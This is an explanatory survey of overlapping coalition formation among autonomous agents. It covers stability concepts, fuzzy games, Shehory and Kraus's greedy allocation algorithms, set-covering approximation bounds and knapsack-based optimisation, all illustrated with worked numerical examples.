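# Overlapping coalition formation among autonomous AI agents: models, algorithms and open problems

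## What an overlapping coalition is and why tasks call for one

Coalition formation is the study of how agents group themselves into teams, called coalitions, to work on tasks, and how the teams divide what they earn. An agent here is a program, robot or AI system that can decide what to work on and with whom. The subject is part of cooperative game theory, and computer scientists took it up in the 1990s as a way to organise systems of many programs or robots. In most of the theory, each agent belongs to exactly one coalition. Coalitions overlap when an agent works in several at once and divides its time, computing power or money among them.

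Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *Stability of Overlapping Coalitions*, accept the one-team rule for robots whose tasks require physical movement, since a robot cannot be in two places at once. The rule suits software much less well. A server runs several computations in parallel, and each computation may need several servers. Similarly, an investor funds several start-ups, and each start-up may need several investors. Teams formed around tasks will therefore often share members. Cohen (2026), in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, credits the first model of this kind to Shehory and Kraus, who designed algorithms for sharing agents among tasks. The game-theoretic definitions below come from Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*.

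### Coalitions and what they earn

In the classical model, a value function *v* assigns each coalition *S* a number *v*(*S*), the amount that coalition earns. A coalition structure is the list of all coalitions that exist at one time, and it is disjoint if each agent is in exactly one of them. Three agents can form five disjoint structures, because they can all join one coalition, all stay separate, or split into a pair and a single agent in three ways. The social welfare of a structure is the total value its coalitions earn.

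If a team performs one task at a time, two teams that each finish a job earn more than the single large team they would form by merging. Economists often assume instead that two separate coalitions never lose by merging. This makes the coalition of all agents, the "grand coalition", at least as good as any other structure, and leaves little to decide about who should team up with whom. Chalkiadakis and colleagues do not make this assumption.

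When agents can divide their resources among coalitions, a description of a coalition must include how much each member contributes. A partial coalition is therefore a vector *r* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), where *r*ⱼ is the fraction of agent *j*'s resources that goes into it, and a zero means that agent *j* is not a member. The value function takes such a vector and returns what the partial coalition earns. An overlapping coalition structure is a finite list of these vectors in which each agent's fractions sum to at most 1. The same vector may appear twice, because the same agents may do the same kind of task twice with equal contributions.

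An agent can be divided into fractions in infinitely many ways, so no program can list all the structures and pick the best. In some games there is no best structure, because the totals approach a limit that no structure reaches. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions: Charting the Tractability Frontier* (Zick, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2014) avoids these problems by using whole units. Agent *i* owns *W*ᵢ units and gives a whole number of them to each coalition, up to *W*ᵢ in total. If every agent owns exactly one unit, the model reduces to the classical game with disjoint teams.

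Limiting agents' resources is one modelling choice, and Chalkiadakis and colleagues mention another, capping the number of coalitions an agent may join. Their results also hold when agents have several resources, such as time and money.

Each coalition divides its value among the agents that contributed to it, in any proportions, and gives nothing to other agents. Each agent must receive at least as much in total as it could earn alone. An outcome of the game consists of the coalition structure and the division of each coalition's value.

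### The threshold task game

Chalkiadakis and colleagues use threshold task games, a simple class of games, as their running example. Each agent has a stock of one resource, called its weight. Each type of task has a threshold *T* and a payment *u*. A partial coalition pools the units its members contribute and earns the payment of the best-paid task whose threshold the total reaches. If the total reaches no threshold, the coalition earns nothing. There are unlimited tasks of every type, so one coalition's choice never leaves fewer tasks for another.

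Their first example has three agents with 2 units each and one type of task, which needs 3 units and pays 1.

| Coalition structure | Units in each team | Total earned |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent alone | 2, 2 and 2 | 0 |
| Agents 1 and 2 together, agent 3 alone | 4 and 2 | 1 |
| All three in one team | 6 | 1 |
| Agent 2 splits its units between agents 1 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 2 |

If two agents form a team, they have one unit more than the task needs, and the third agent is one unit short of performing a task alone. A single team of three has enough units for two tasks but performs only one. If agent 2 gives one unit to agent 1's team and one to agent 3's, both teams reach the threshold exactly. Written as vectors of the fraction of its units each agent contributes, the two partial coalitions are (1, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 1). The agents earn 2, which is the most they can earn because six units are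 enough for only two tasks.

Allowing overlap never lowers the best total in such a game, because all the disjoint structures remain available, and it can raise that total without limit. Chalkiadakis and colleagues give the example of a single agent with *w* units and tasks that each need 1 unit and yield a value of 1. The agent obtains 1 if it must commit to one task and *w* if it can split its units among several.

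The second example is a slightly questionable case of overlap because it has only one agent. Its gain comes entirely from the convention that a coalition performs one task. The same convention partly explains the gain in the three-agent game. If the grand coalition could run two tasks at once, it would also earn 2, without any formal overlap. But some agent would still have to work on both tasks, and the coalition structure would no longer show which agent did. That information matters when an agent considers leaving.

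The game also assumes that a unit is worth the same wherever an agent uses it and that moving between teams takes no time. The three-agent result depends on these assumptions. If agent 2 lost even a tenth of a unit by switching between its two teams, one team would fall short of 3 and the total would drop back to 1.

### The planner's question and the agents' question

A planner who controls all the agents wants to find the structure that earns the most. If the agents are self-interested or belong to different owners, they may leave, so the structure and payments must also give them reason to stay. Zick and colleagues divide this into four computational problems. One is the planner's problem. The other three concern stability: how much a given group could earn by leaving, whether a given outcome is stable, and how to find a stable outcome if one exists.

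Many of these problems are NP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes". No algorithm can quickly solve every instance of an NP-hard problem unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem in NP can also be solved quickly.

Chalkiadakis and colleagues find that overlap makes the planner's work easier in threshold task games, even though it adds many possible structures. With disjoint teams, the planner has to pack indivisible agents into groups that reach the thresholds, and deciding whether the agents can earn a given total is NP-hard even with one type of task and small numbers. With overlap, the planner can pool all the agents' units and choose which tasks to use them for. This is the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of fixed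 size. It is still NP-hard in general, but a standard algorithm solves it quickly when the numbers are small or there are at most two types of task. Pooling works because units from different agents are interchangeable in these games, which is a strong assumption for agents with different skills.

### What makes agents stay

An agent or group deviates when it withdraws some or all of its resources to earn more another way. The core, the best-known stability concept, is the set of outcomes from which no group can profitably deviate. When teams are disjoint, an outcome is in the core exactly when every possible group *S* receives at least *v*(*S*) in total, the amount it could earn by itself.

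The three-agent game fails this test if teams must be disjoint. At most one team earns anything, so the agents have 1 to share. Suppose agents 1 and 2 work together and take ½ each. Agent 3, which has nothing, can offer agent 2 a payment of 0.6 to change partners and keep 0.4 for itself. Agent 1 then has nothing and can offer agent 3 more than 0.4. Any division of the 1 gives at least one agent a positive payment, so the other two together receive less than 1 and could earn 1 without it. No division is therefore stable, and the core is empty.

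If coalitions can overlap, the same three agents can reach a stable outcome. Agent 2 splits its units between two teams, one with each of the other agents, and each team completes a task worth 1. The total is 2, and each agent receives ⅔, with agent 2 collecting ⅓ from each team. No group can do better by leaving. A single agent cannot finish a task, a pair has 4 units and could earn only 1 instead of the 4/3 it already receives, and all three together cannot earn more than 2. More generally, if deviators lose everything they earned with the agents they leave behind, any division of the total in which no agent gets more than 1 is stable.

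Overlap can make a stable game unstable, as an example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues shows. Agent 1 has 9 units and agents 2 and 3 have 1 each. A large task needs 8 units and pays 100, and a small one needs 2 and pays 1. With disjoint teams, agent 1 does the large task alone, the other two share the small one, and nobody can gain by moving. If agents may split their units between tasks, agent 1 can also use its spare unit on the small task. Either agent 2 or agent 3 earns at most ½ from that task, so agent 1 can offer that agent ⅔ to work with it instead and keep ⅓. Every outcome allows some move of this kind, so the core is empty.

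Overlap also complicates what it means to leave a team. An agent in only one team either stays or goes, but an agent in several can, for each team, quit, reduce its contribution or keep its contribution unchanged. In the stable outcome above, agent 2 might withdraw its unit from the team with agent 1 but keep working with agent 3. Whether it is still entitled to its ⅓ from agent 3's team depends on how agent 3 reacts, which the value function does not specify. Chalkiadakis and colleagues therefore define three versions of the core, which differ in what deviators may still earn from coalitions they share with others. The ⅔ division is stable under all three.

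An arrangement is in the core if no group of agents would gain by leaving together, and it is Nash stable if no single agent would gain by changing its memberships while the others keep theirs. An arrangement can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, agent A might be paired with B, and C with D, when A and C would rather work with each other and all four dislike teams of three. This arrangement is Nash stable because if A or C moved alone, it would only create a team of three. It is not in the core, because A and C would gain by leaving together. Conversely, an arrangement in the core is not Nash stable if an agent would gain by joining a team that doesn't want it.

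Researchers mostly study Nash stability in hedonic games, where agents have preferences over their teammates and no payments are made. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) defines them by the condition that an agent cares only about which agents are in its own coalition. In its introductory example, three agents like pairs best, being alone second and a team of three least. Agent 1 prefers agent 2 as a partner, agent 2 prefers agent 3, and agent 3 prefers agent 1. Whichever pair forms, one of its members would rather be with the agent outside, and that agent would rather have a partner than be alone. No coalition structure is core stable or Nash stable. If payments were allowed, agents could sometimes end this cycle by paying a partner to stay.

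In standard hedonic games, coalitions are disjoint by definition. Cohen lets each agent choose a set of coalitions to join, and the agent's total utility is the sum of what it gets from its teammates in each. The model restricts which sets an agent may choose and has no stock of resources to divide, so "overlapping" means something slightly different from what it means in the 2010 game.

### Partial coalitions and fuzzy games

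The idea that an agent can participate partially in a coalition is older than overlapping coalition games. Aubin (1981), in *Cooperative Fuzzy Games*, gave each player a "rate of participation" between 0 and 1 and defined a coalition's value as a function of the vector of these rates. This is formally the same value function as the one for partial coalitions, but the games differ in their outcomes. In Aubin's games, the only outcome is that the grand coalition forms and divides its value, and there is no coalition structure.

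The two theories also differ on what happens when an agent withdraws. Aubin's core requires that, for every vector *r*, the agents' payments, each multiplied by that agent's rate *r*ᵢ, add up to at least *v*(*r*). In effect, an agent that withdraws 40 per cent of its resources expects to keep 60 per cent of its old payment. This is less odd in Aubin's setting, where he assumes that value scales with participation, so a coalition earns half as much if every agent halves its rate. The value of a task with a threshold does not scale this way.

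Chalkiadakis and colleagues show the consequence with two agents that have 10 units each. A large task needs 20 units and is worth 20, and a small one needs 7 and is worth 9. The sensible outcome is to do the large task and take 10 each, and no agent or pair has a real reason to leave it. If both agents withdraw 70 per cent of their resources, they have 14 units, enough for two small tasks worth 18 in total, whereas 70 per cent of their original payoff is 14. By Aubin's test, this is a profitable deviation. It remains one however the agents divide the 20, so every outcome fails the test and the fuzzy core is empty. But the 6 units left behind cannot complete any task, so the agents would really be exchanging 20 for 18.

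One can translate an overlapping game into a fuzzy one by giving each vector the value of the best set of tasks its resources could complete. The two games then have the same totals, but the fuzzy one doesn't record which tasks the agents are doing or with whom, so one cannot tell whose work a withdrawal would damage. The translation also hides the planner's problem inside the value function, so computing a coalition's value can require solving a knapsack problem.

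Recent papers still draw this distinction. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (Riday, Shajalal and Stevens, 2026) describes Aubin's vector as graded participation in a single coalition, and overlapping games as a search for the best or most stable way to divide agents among several. *Core of cooperative fuzzy games with coalition structures* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds coalition structures to fuzzy games, but its formal definition rules out overlap because no player may have a positive participation rate in two groups. The paper nevertheless describes the result as a model of overlapping groups. In its example, one enterprise takes part in a technical collaboration at a rate of 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is not assigned to any other group.

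## Shehory and Kraus's algorithms for sharing agents among tasks

Shehory and Kraus (1996), in *Formation of overlapping coalitions for precedence-ordered task-execution among autonomous agents*, argue that limiting each agent to one coalition may waste resources and capabilities. Their algorithms are for agents that all want the system as a whole to earn as much as possible, regardless of which agent earns it. The agents face the same problem as a central planner would, but they have to work out the teams among themselves by exchanging messages.

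Two years later, *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (1998), by the same two authors, brought together algorithms for disjoint coalitions, overlapping coalitions, tasks that agents must perform in a certain order, and open systems that change over time. It became one of the field's standard works and won an influential paper award from the international foundation for research on multi-agent systems (Bar-Ilan University, *IFAAMAS Influential Paper Award, 2014*).

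### Capabilities and requirements

Each agent in the model has a vector of capabilities, which lists how much it has of each resource or skill. Each task has a vector of requirements of the same length. A coalition can perform a task if its members' contributions add up to at least the required amount of every capability. For example, if the two capabilities are processor units and storage units, an agent with (4, 0) and an agent with (0, 4) can together perform a task that needs (3, 3), which neither could do alone.

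Unlike in the basic threshold task game, there are several kinds of resource and a fixed list of tasks, and the agents perform each task at most once.

Adding up agents' capabilities makes sense for resources they can pool, such as processor time or money, but less so for robots. If a task needs a camera mounted on a gripper, a robot with a camera and another with a gripper can't do it, even though their combined capabilities meet the requirement.

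A coalition's value is what it gains from the task minus the costs of working together. Rahwan and Jennings (2007), in *An algorithm for distributing coalitional value calculations among cooperating agents*, note that coordination and communication costs grow with coalition size, so the largest team is often not the best one. This partly justifies the model's most important restriction, a cap *k* on the number of agents in a coalition.

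Capping coalitions at *k* members makes the problem manageable. Twenty-five agents can form 33,554,431 different coalitions, but only 2,625 have three members or fewer. If *k* stays fixed while the number of agents *n* grows, the number of permitted coalitions grows roughly as *n*ᵏ, which is polynomial rather than exponential. Even so, a hundred agents can form 166,750 coalitions of up to three members and about 79 million of up to five.

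### How the agents divide the evaluations

Before the agents can choose a coalition, they need to know what each permitted coalition could earn, so they divide the calculations among themselves. Rahwan and Jennings describe the procedure as follows. Each agent lists all the permitted coalitions to which it could belong. It contacts another agent from these coalitions, commits to evaluating some of the coalitions that contain them both, and tells that agent which ones. The other agent deletes them from its own list. The first agent likewise deletes any coalitions that other agents tell it they will evaluate. It evaluates the coalitions it has committed to, and continues until it has no agents left to contact.

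Agents still evaluate some coalitions more than once, because each message goes to only one agent. If agent 1 tells agent 2 that it will evaluate the coalition {1, 2, 3}, agent 3 does not receive the message, so the coalition stays on agent 3's list and agent 3 may evaluate it too.

Rahwan and Jennings simulated this procedure with 10 to 25 agents and no cap on coalition size. With 25 agents, it took 109 seconds on a desktop computer. The agents sent each other 1.15 billion bytes and made 383 million redundant evaluations, evaluating each coalition about twelve times on average.

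Without negotiation, each of the 25 agents would evaluate every coalition that contained it, making about 419 million evaluations in total. With negotiation they made about 417 million, a saving of less than 1 per cent. With 10 agents, the saving was 14 per cent. The 25 agents did share the work evenly, with the largest and smallest shares differing by about half a per cent of the average.

Rahwan and Jennings replace the negotiation with a rule each agent can apply alone. For each coalition size, all the agents use the same ordered list of coalitions, and each agent calculates which part of the list it should evaluate. With six agents, for example, the list of three-member coalitions has 20 entries, running from {4, 5, 6} to {1, 2, 3}. Each agent takes three, and two agents take one more each. Dividing each size separately keeps the shares fair, because larger coalitions usually take longer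 to evaluate.

This rule needs no messages and produces no duplicate evaluations. An agent can work out each coalition from the previous one, so it needs to store only one at a time. With 25 agents, the division took 0.02 seconds, and each agent needed 4 bytes to store its current coalition instead of 67 million bytes for a full list.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the older procedure, which its designers intended for small coalitions. With a cap of three, each of the 25 agents belongs to only 301 permitted coalitions, so duplicate work hardly matters. Rahwan and Jennings report that the ratio between the two methods stays broadly the same under a cap, but the absolute savings are far smaller. The simulations also test only who does the evaluations, not how good the resulting coalitions are.

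### Choosing one coalition at a time

After the evaluations, the agents choose coalitions in rounds. Each agent announces the best pair of coalition and task it has found, and the agents adopt the best pair announced. The members of that coalition commit the capabilities the task requires and subtract them from their vectors. All the agents then remove the task from their lists, re-evaluate the coalitions whose members now have less capability left, and begin another round. They stop when no coalition can gain from a remaining task.

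This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best available option at each step and never reverses a choice. It is also "any-time", so if the agents have to stop early, they can still use the coalitions they have already formed.

The subtraction step lets coalitions overlap. Rahwan and Jennings explain that an agent drops out only after it has used up everything it has.

A small example shows the procedure at work. Agent A has capabilities (4, 0), agent B has (0, 4) and agent C has (2, 2), where the numbers are again processor units and storage units. A coalition may have at most two members. There are three tasks:

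- Task X needs (3, 3) and pays 10.
- Task Y needs (3, 1) and pays 6.
- Task Z needs (0, 2) and pays 4.

Each member of a coalition costs it 1 in coordination, so a coalition of two that performs task X has a value of 8.

Six coalitions are permitted (three single agents and three pairs), so each agent can evaluate two. In the first round, the best option is for A and B to perform X, for a value of 8. The best options for Y and Z are worth 4 and 3. A and B therefore take X, which leaves A with one processor unit and B with one storage unit.

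| Round | Task | Contributions | Value | What the agents have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | A gives (3, 0), B gives (0, 3) | 8 | A (1, 0), B (0, 1), C (2, 2) |
| 2 | Y | A gives (1, 0), C gives (2, 1) | 4 | A (0, 0), B (0, 1), C (0, 1) |
| 3 | Z | B gives (0, 1), C gives (0, 1) | 2 | Nothing |

In the second round, A and C perform Y together for a value of 4, since C performing Z alone would yield only 3. A then has nothing left and drops out, while B and C have just enough storage between them to perform Z. The total value is 14, the highest possible here, and every agent belongs to two coalitions. If each agent could join only one, the best plan would be for A and B to perform X and C to perform Z, for a total of 11.

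Each round of the algorithm completes a task, so *m* tasks take at most *m* rounds. In each round, the agents check at most *m* tasks for each permitted coalition. There are roughly *n*ᵏ permitted coalitions, so the agents make at most on the order of *m*²*n*ᵏ checks in total, which they divide among themselves. The time each check takes depends on the application and, according to Rahwan and Jennings, can be anywhere from linear to exponential. Capping coalition size therefore does not by itself guarantee a fast algorithm.

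### When the greedy choice is a mistake

The greedy procedure found the best plan in that example, but it would miss the best plan for a different set of tasks. Suppose the same three agents, with the same coordination costs, have one large task that needs (4, 4) and is worth 12, and three small tasks, each of which needs (2, 2) and is worth 9.

The large task is worth 10 to A and B, more than any other option, so they take it and use up all their units. C then performs one small task alone for 8, bringing the total to 18. If A and B had instead performed two small tasks worth 7 each, the total would have been 22. The greedy procedure cannot find this plan because it compares single coalitions. It picks 10 over 7 without accounting for the second small task that A and B could perform with the same units.

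This weakness is worse when some tasks cannot begin until others are complete, which *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* treats as a separate case. A preparatory task may earn little or nothing itself but make a valuable task possible, and a procedure based only on immediate value will postpone it.

For example, suppose an agent has 4 units. Task P needs 1 unit and is worth nothing, and task Q needs 3 units and is worth 10 but cannot begin until P is complete. Task R needs 2 units and is worth 5. The agent can start with P or R, and a simple greedy rule picks R. Only 2 units remain, which is too few for Q, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

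One remedy is to score each task together with all the unfinished tasks that must come before it. P and Q would then count as one package, worth 10, and the agent would choose it over R. To score a package, the agents must find a coalition for every task in it, and the units they give to one task are no longer available for the next.

Agents can also reject packages that share a task, even when doing the packages together would be profitable. Suppose two tasks each bring in 5 and both depend on the same preparatory task, which costs 6. Each package on its own loses 1, so the agents would reject both, although doing all three tasks would gain 4.

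Subtraction also causes a problem for tasks done in sequence, because it assumes that a task uses up every capability assigned to it. Money and fuel are used up, but a processor is free again once a task ends. If the units in the example above were processors, the agent could use the same ones for P, Q and R in turn and earn 15. To do this, the agents need a schedule as well as a list of coalitions. Shehory later returned to interdependent tasks with Ahmadoun, Bonzon and colleagues in *Decentralized Coalition Structure Formation for Interdependent Tasks Allocation*.

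### The link to set covering

A greedy procedure can miss the best plan, and a well-known problem called set covering helps show how far off it can be. The input is a collection of elements and a list of sets, each with a cost, and the aim is to choose sets that together contain every element at the lowest total cost. If the elements are agents and the sets are coalitions with tasks assigned to them, a cover is a list of coalitions that puts every agent to work. The chosen sets may overlap, which distinguishes set covering from set partitioning, where the sets must be disjoint and so correspond to disjoint coalitions.

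Set covering is NP-hard, but in 1979 Vašek Chvátal analysed a greedy method for it. At each step, the method picks the set with the lowest cost per newly covered element. Shehory and Kraus adapted this method so that agents could carry it out together.

The guarantee has a short proof. Whenever the greedy method picks a set, we split the set's cost equally among the elements it covers for the first time. These shares add up to the total cost of the greedy solution.

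Now take any set *S* from the best possible cover, with cost *c* and *d* elements. When the greedy method is about to cover the first element of *S*, all *d* are still uncovered. It could pick *S* at a price of *c*/*d* per element, so it charges that element no more than this. The next element of *S* costs at most *c*/(*d* − 1), and so on, until the last costs at most *c*. The elements of *S* therefore cost at most

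*c* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*).

Summing this over all the sets in the best cover shows that the greedy solution costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* times as much as the best one, where *k* is the size of the largest set. The factor is about 1.83 when *k* is 3, 2.28 when *k* is 5 and 2.93 when *k* is 10. It grows only logarithmically with *k*, and Rahwan and Jennings describe the guarantee of Shehory and Kraus's algorithms as a logarithmic bound of this kind.

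Task allocation doesn't match set covering exactly. The proof assumes that *S* remains available until the greedy method has covered all its elements. But agents use up their capabilities, so an early choice can make a good coalition impossible later, as happened when A and B took the large task. A cover also has to include every agent, whereas a sensible plan may leave some idle.

The bound also compares the result only with the best plan that respects the size cap. If the cap is two and the most valuable task needs three different specialists, the agents will never consider that task. Rahwan and Jennings point out that the bound therefore gives no guarantee relative to the best plan without a cap. They cite a proof by Sandholm and colleagues that, for disjoint coalitions, no algorithm can give such a guarantee without searching an exponential number of coalition structures, because an unexamined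 coalition could be worth more than all the others together.

### A guarantee on cost is not a guarantee on value

Service and Adams (2011) point out in *Coalition Formation for Task Allocation* that the set-covering bound applies to cost, whereas the agents aim to maximise value.

One way to turn value into cost is to take the reciprocal, so a coalition worth 100 has a cost of 0.01 and one worth 1 has a cost of 1. Suppose the best plan has two coalitions, worth 100 and 1, and another plan has two coalitions worth 1 each. The total costs are 1.01 and 2, so the second plan's cost is within a factor of 2 of the best plan's, but its total value is 2, compared with 101 for the best plan.

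The same thing happens if value is payment minus expenses. Suppose a set of tasks pays 100 and the cheapest way to perform them all costs 50, for a profit of 50. A plan that costs 100 satisfies a factor-of-2 guarantee on cost but makes no profit.

For any fixed cap on coalition size, Service and Adams's own algorithms directly guarantee a total value within a constant factor of the best possible under that cap. When each agent can join only one coalition, agents can achieve such a guarantee by repeatedly picking the most valuable coalition still available. Each coalition they pick has at most *k* agents, so it can block at most *k* coalitions in the best plan by taking their members, and one more by taking that coalition's task. None of the blocked coalitions is worth more than the one picked, so this greedy plan earns at least 1/(*k* + 1) of the best total, or a quarter when *k* is 3.

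This argument fails when agents can divide their resources. Suppose a single agent has 100 units, and one task needs all 100 and is worth 11, while a hundred small tasks each need 1 unit and are worth 10. Under the greedy rule, the agent does the large task and earns 11, although it could have earned 1,000 from the small ones. The large task blocks a hundred others even though only one agent is involved, so a cap on coalition size no longer limits the loss.

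Ranking tasks by value per unit would solve this case but cause a different mistake. Given a 1-unit task worth 2 and a 100-unit task worth 100, the agent would take the small one first and then have too few units left for the large one. Exact search avoids both mistakes but can take far longer.

### Agents with interests of their own

Shehory, Sycara and Jha (1997), in *Multi-agent Coordination through Coalition Formation*, built coalition formation into a working system of agents that gathered and filtered information from the web. They found that these theoretical algorithms caused problems in a real system, and showed how to relax some of the restrictive assumptions.

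The assumption of a shared goal is harder to relax. The procedure relies on agents to report their capabilities honestly, evaluate the coalitions they promised to, and join whichever coalition is best for the group. It does not specify how a coalition should divide what it earns, because agents with a shared goal have no reason to care. Rahwan and Jennings also assume honest reporting. They suggest that their method could work for self-interested agents if a mechanism rewarded them for doing their share and reporting the true results, but they leave designing that mechanism to future work.

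The example with tasks X, Y and Z shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the agents belong to different owners, and each coalition divides its value equally. C receives 2 from task Y and 1 from task Z, a total of 3. If C hides its two processor units, A and C can no longer perform Y, and C performs Z alone. C still earns 3 and has two processor units free to use elsewhere. The total value falls from 14 to 11, and A and B bear the whole loss.

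## Finding the most valuable set of overlapping coalitions

Agents that report their capabilities honestly and want the group to do well still need a good plan. The greedy procedure can miss the best plan because it commits to one coalition at a time. An exact method has to compare whole plans, and how hard that is depends largely on whether it matters which agent does what.

### Pooling several resources

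*Optimising Social Welfare in Multi-Resource Threshold Task Games* (Habib, Polukarov and Gerding, 2017) extends the threshold task game to several resources, such as sensors and bytes of memory, which agents own in whole units. Each task has a threshold for every resource, and each type of task is available only a fixed number of times.

For example, suppose that agents A, B and C have (3, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 2) units, where the first number is processor units and the second is memory units. There are two types of task:

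- Type 1 needs (2, 3) and pays 2. The agents can do it up to three times.
- Type 2 needs (4, 1) and pays 3. The agents can do it up to twice.

If the teams must be disjoint and each does one task, the best total is 5, earned when A does a type 1 task alone and B and C do a type 2 task together. No other grouping earns more than 3, because neither B nor C can finish a task alone.

If the agents can split their units, only the totals matter. Together they have 8 processor units and 7 memory units, which limits them to the following plans (leaving out plans with room for another task).

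| Type 1 tasks | Type 2 tasks | Units needed | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (8, 2) | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | (8, 7) | 7 |

The best total is therefore 7, and the plan that earns it uses every unit.

This is a knapsack problem with one capacity for each resource. The items are tasks, an item's size in each dimension is the task's threshold for that resource, and the capacities are the agents' combined stocks. The agents' identities don't matter because a task has the same value whoever contributes to it, and agents can combine their units in any proportions. A thousand agents with 8 processor units and 7 memory units in total would pose the same search problem as these three.

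### Dealing the resources back to the agents

The knapsack solution selects the tasks but not the agents who will do them, so the planner has to assign the agents' resource units afterwards. Habib (2020) gives a simple procedure for this in *Optimising Social Welfare in Practical Cooperative Settings*. It goes through the chosen tasks in order and, for each resource, takes as many units as it can from the current agent. When that agent runs out of the resource, the procedure moves to the next agent, returning to the first after the last. There are always enough units, because the knapsack solution never uses more than the agents have in total.

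In the example, the procedure produces these teams:

| Task | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type 1 task | (2, 3) | – | – |
| Second type 1 task | – | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Type 2 task | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |

The number of steps grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of chosen tasks, resources and agents, so this stage is quick even for large groups.

The procedure doesn't take team size into account. For the second type 1 task, B could give one memory unit and C could give both its processor units and both its memory units. A and B could then do the type 2 task by themselves. The total would still be 7, but no team would have more than two members. If working together has a cost, as it does in Shehory and Kraus's model, this assignment is better than the original, but the knapsack search gives both the same value.

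A cap on team size can make the pooled answer wrong. If every agent had to work alone, the search would still return 7, although the agents could earn only 2. The reduction is exact for the game Habib and colleagues define, but that game leaves out much of what makes real teams hard to organise.

### Searching for the best plan

Habib and colleagues prove that the pooled problem is NP-hard. They describe the problem with two or more resources as strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. This overstates the difficulty when the number of resources is fixed, because the planner can keep a table with one entry for each combination of remaining units. The example needs only 9 × 8 = 72 entries, but the table grows exponentially with the number of resources. Ten resources with 100 units each would need more than 10²⁰ entries.

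Their first algorithm uses branch and bound instead. It sets the number of type 1 tasks, then the number of type 2 tasks, and so on, so the possible plans form a tree. For each unfinished plan, it calculates an upper bound on the value the plan could reach once completed. If that bound is no higher than the value of a plan already found, the algorithm can discard the branch.

To compute the bound quickly, the algorithm adds all the resources together, allows fractions of tasks, and fills the remaining capacity with the tasks worth the most per unit. In the example, the agents have 15 units in total and each task of either type needs 5. The upper bound is 6 for a plan with no type 1 tasks, 8 for a plan with one, and 7 for a plan with two. Three type 1 tasks are impossible because they would need 9 memory units.

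The search first explores the branch with two type 1 tasks, since it has the highest value so far, and finds the plan worth 7. The branch with none can't beat that. The branch with one has a bound above 7, but its best plan is worth only 5. The bound was too high because it allowed for two type 2 tasks, which would need 8 processor units, and the 10 remaining units are 6 processor units and 4 memory units.

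The second algorithm sorts the available tasks into classes and chooses one combination of tasks from each class. If one class contains the three type 1 tasks and another contains the two type 2 tasks, the planner can pick zero to three tasks from the first and zero to two from the second, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 choices. The planner could instead form two classes that each contain one task of each type, and a third class with the remaining type 1 task. That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 choices for the same 12 plans, so the choice of classes affects how much work the search repeats.

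### What the tests found

Habib and colleagues tested the algorithms on random knapsack problems with six types of task. In some problems, a task's value was random. In others, it was 10 more than the total number of units the task required, which makes tasks harder to rank because their values closely follow the units they require. The tests also varied how scarce resources were, measured as the units available as a share of those needed to do every available task.

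The first algorithm slowed down sharply at around 200 available tasks, and some runs took several minutes. It was generally faster when the agents had 80 to 100 per cent of the units needed to do all the tasks, because fewer then had to be left out.

Habib and colleagues ran the second algorithm on problems with 207 available tasks. The last column compares the plans it found with the best possible ones.

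| Resources available | Task values | Running time | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | Follow requirements | 37–38 milliseconds | 97.06% in every case |
| 80–100% | Random | 0.4–21 seconds, average 5.6 | 86.08–98.84%, average 94.45% |
| 60–80% | Not separated in the reported average | Average of about 17 minutes | 93.15–95.83%, average 95.56% |

They also tried stopping the second algorithm early. When values followed requirements, it found equally good plans within half a millisecond. When values were random, it averaged 85.55 per cent of the best total after one second and gained only another 0.4 percentage points by 20 seconds.

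Habib and colleagues conclude that the second algorithm is more efficient on some problems. But the comparison is uneven, because the first algorithm finds the best plan and the second can stop before finding it. The second adapts an older algorithm whose stopping rule is faulty. In a counterexample that Habib and colleagues give, the older algorithm stops at a plan worth 37 when one worth 38 is available.

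The second algorithm's step for removing duplicate combinations can also remove plans that aren't duplicates. In the three-class version above, it leaves no way to do two type 2 tasks without a type 1 task. That plan is worth 6 and would be the best one if the agents had 8 processor units but only 2 memory units.

In Habib's later preliminary experiments, the second algorithm took longer than the first once it had a correct stopping rule. Habib then stopped it after half a millisecond on 100 problems where resources were fairly plentiful. The best possible total was on average 1.27 times the algorithm's total when values followed requirements, and 1.44 times when values were random. The second algorithm is therefore useful for getting a rough plan almost immediately, but the first is better for finding the best plan.

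None of the tests included a standard integer-programming solver, which would be the obvious tool for a problem of this form. The tests also had no agents, because the researchers generated the knapsack problems directly. This is reasonable given the reduction, but the results don't cover cases where the agents' identities matter.

### When it matters who works with whom

If some pairs of programmers work better together than others, the planner can't calculate what a coalition earns by adding up its members' hours. Zick and colleagues study this more general problem. They allow any value function that a program can compute quickly, and ask whether the agents can earn at least a given total.

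For a small group, the program can again use a table, which records the most the agents can earn with each combination of units they might have left. To fill in an entry, the program tries every coalition the agents could form next and looks up the most they can earn with the units that remain. The table has 4³ = 64 entries for three agents with 3 units each, but about 1.1 trillion for twenty such agents.

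Zick and colleagues prove that finding the most valuable set of overlapping coalitions among many agents is NP-hard, even if each coalition has at most two agents and each agent has at most 3 units. Their proof uses the exact cover problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the three-element sets in a given list can cover a collection of elements without overlapping.

Each element becomes an agent with 1 unit, and each set becomes an agent with 3 units. A set agent can earn 5 by working alone with all its units. It can instead pair with the agents for its elements, and each pair earns 2 when both partners contribute 1 unit. Working with all three elements earns 6 and working with only two earns 4, so a set agent should leave its solo work only if it can get all three.

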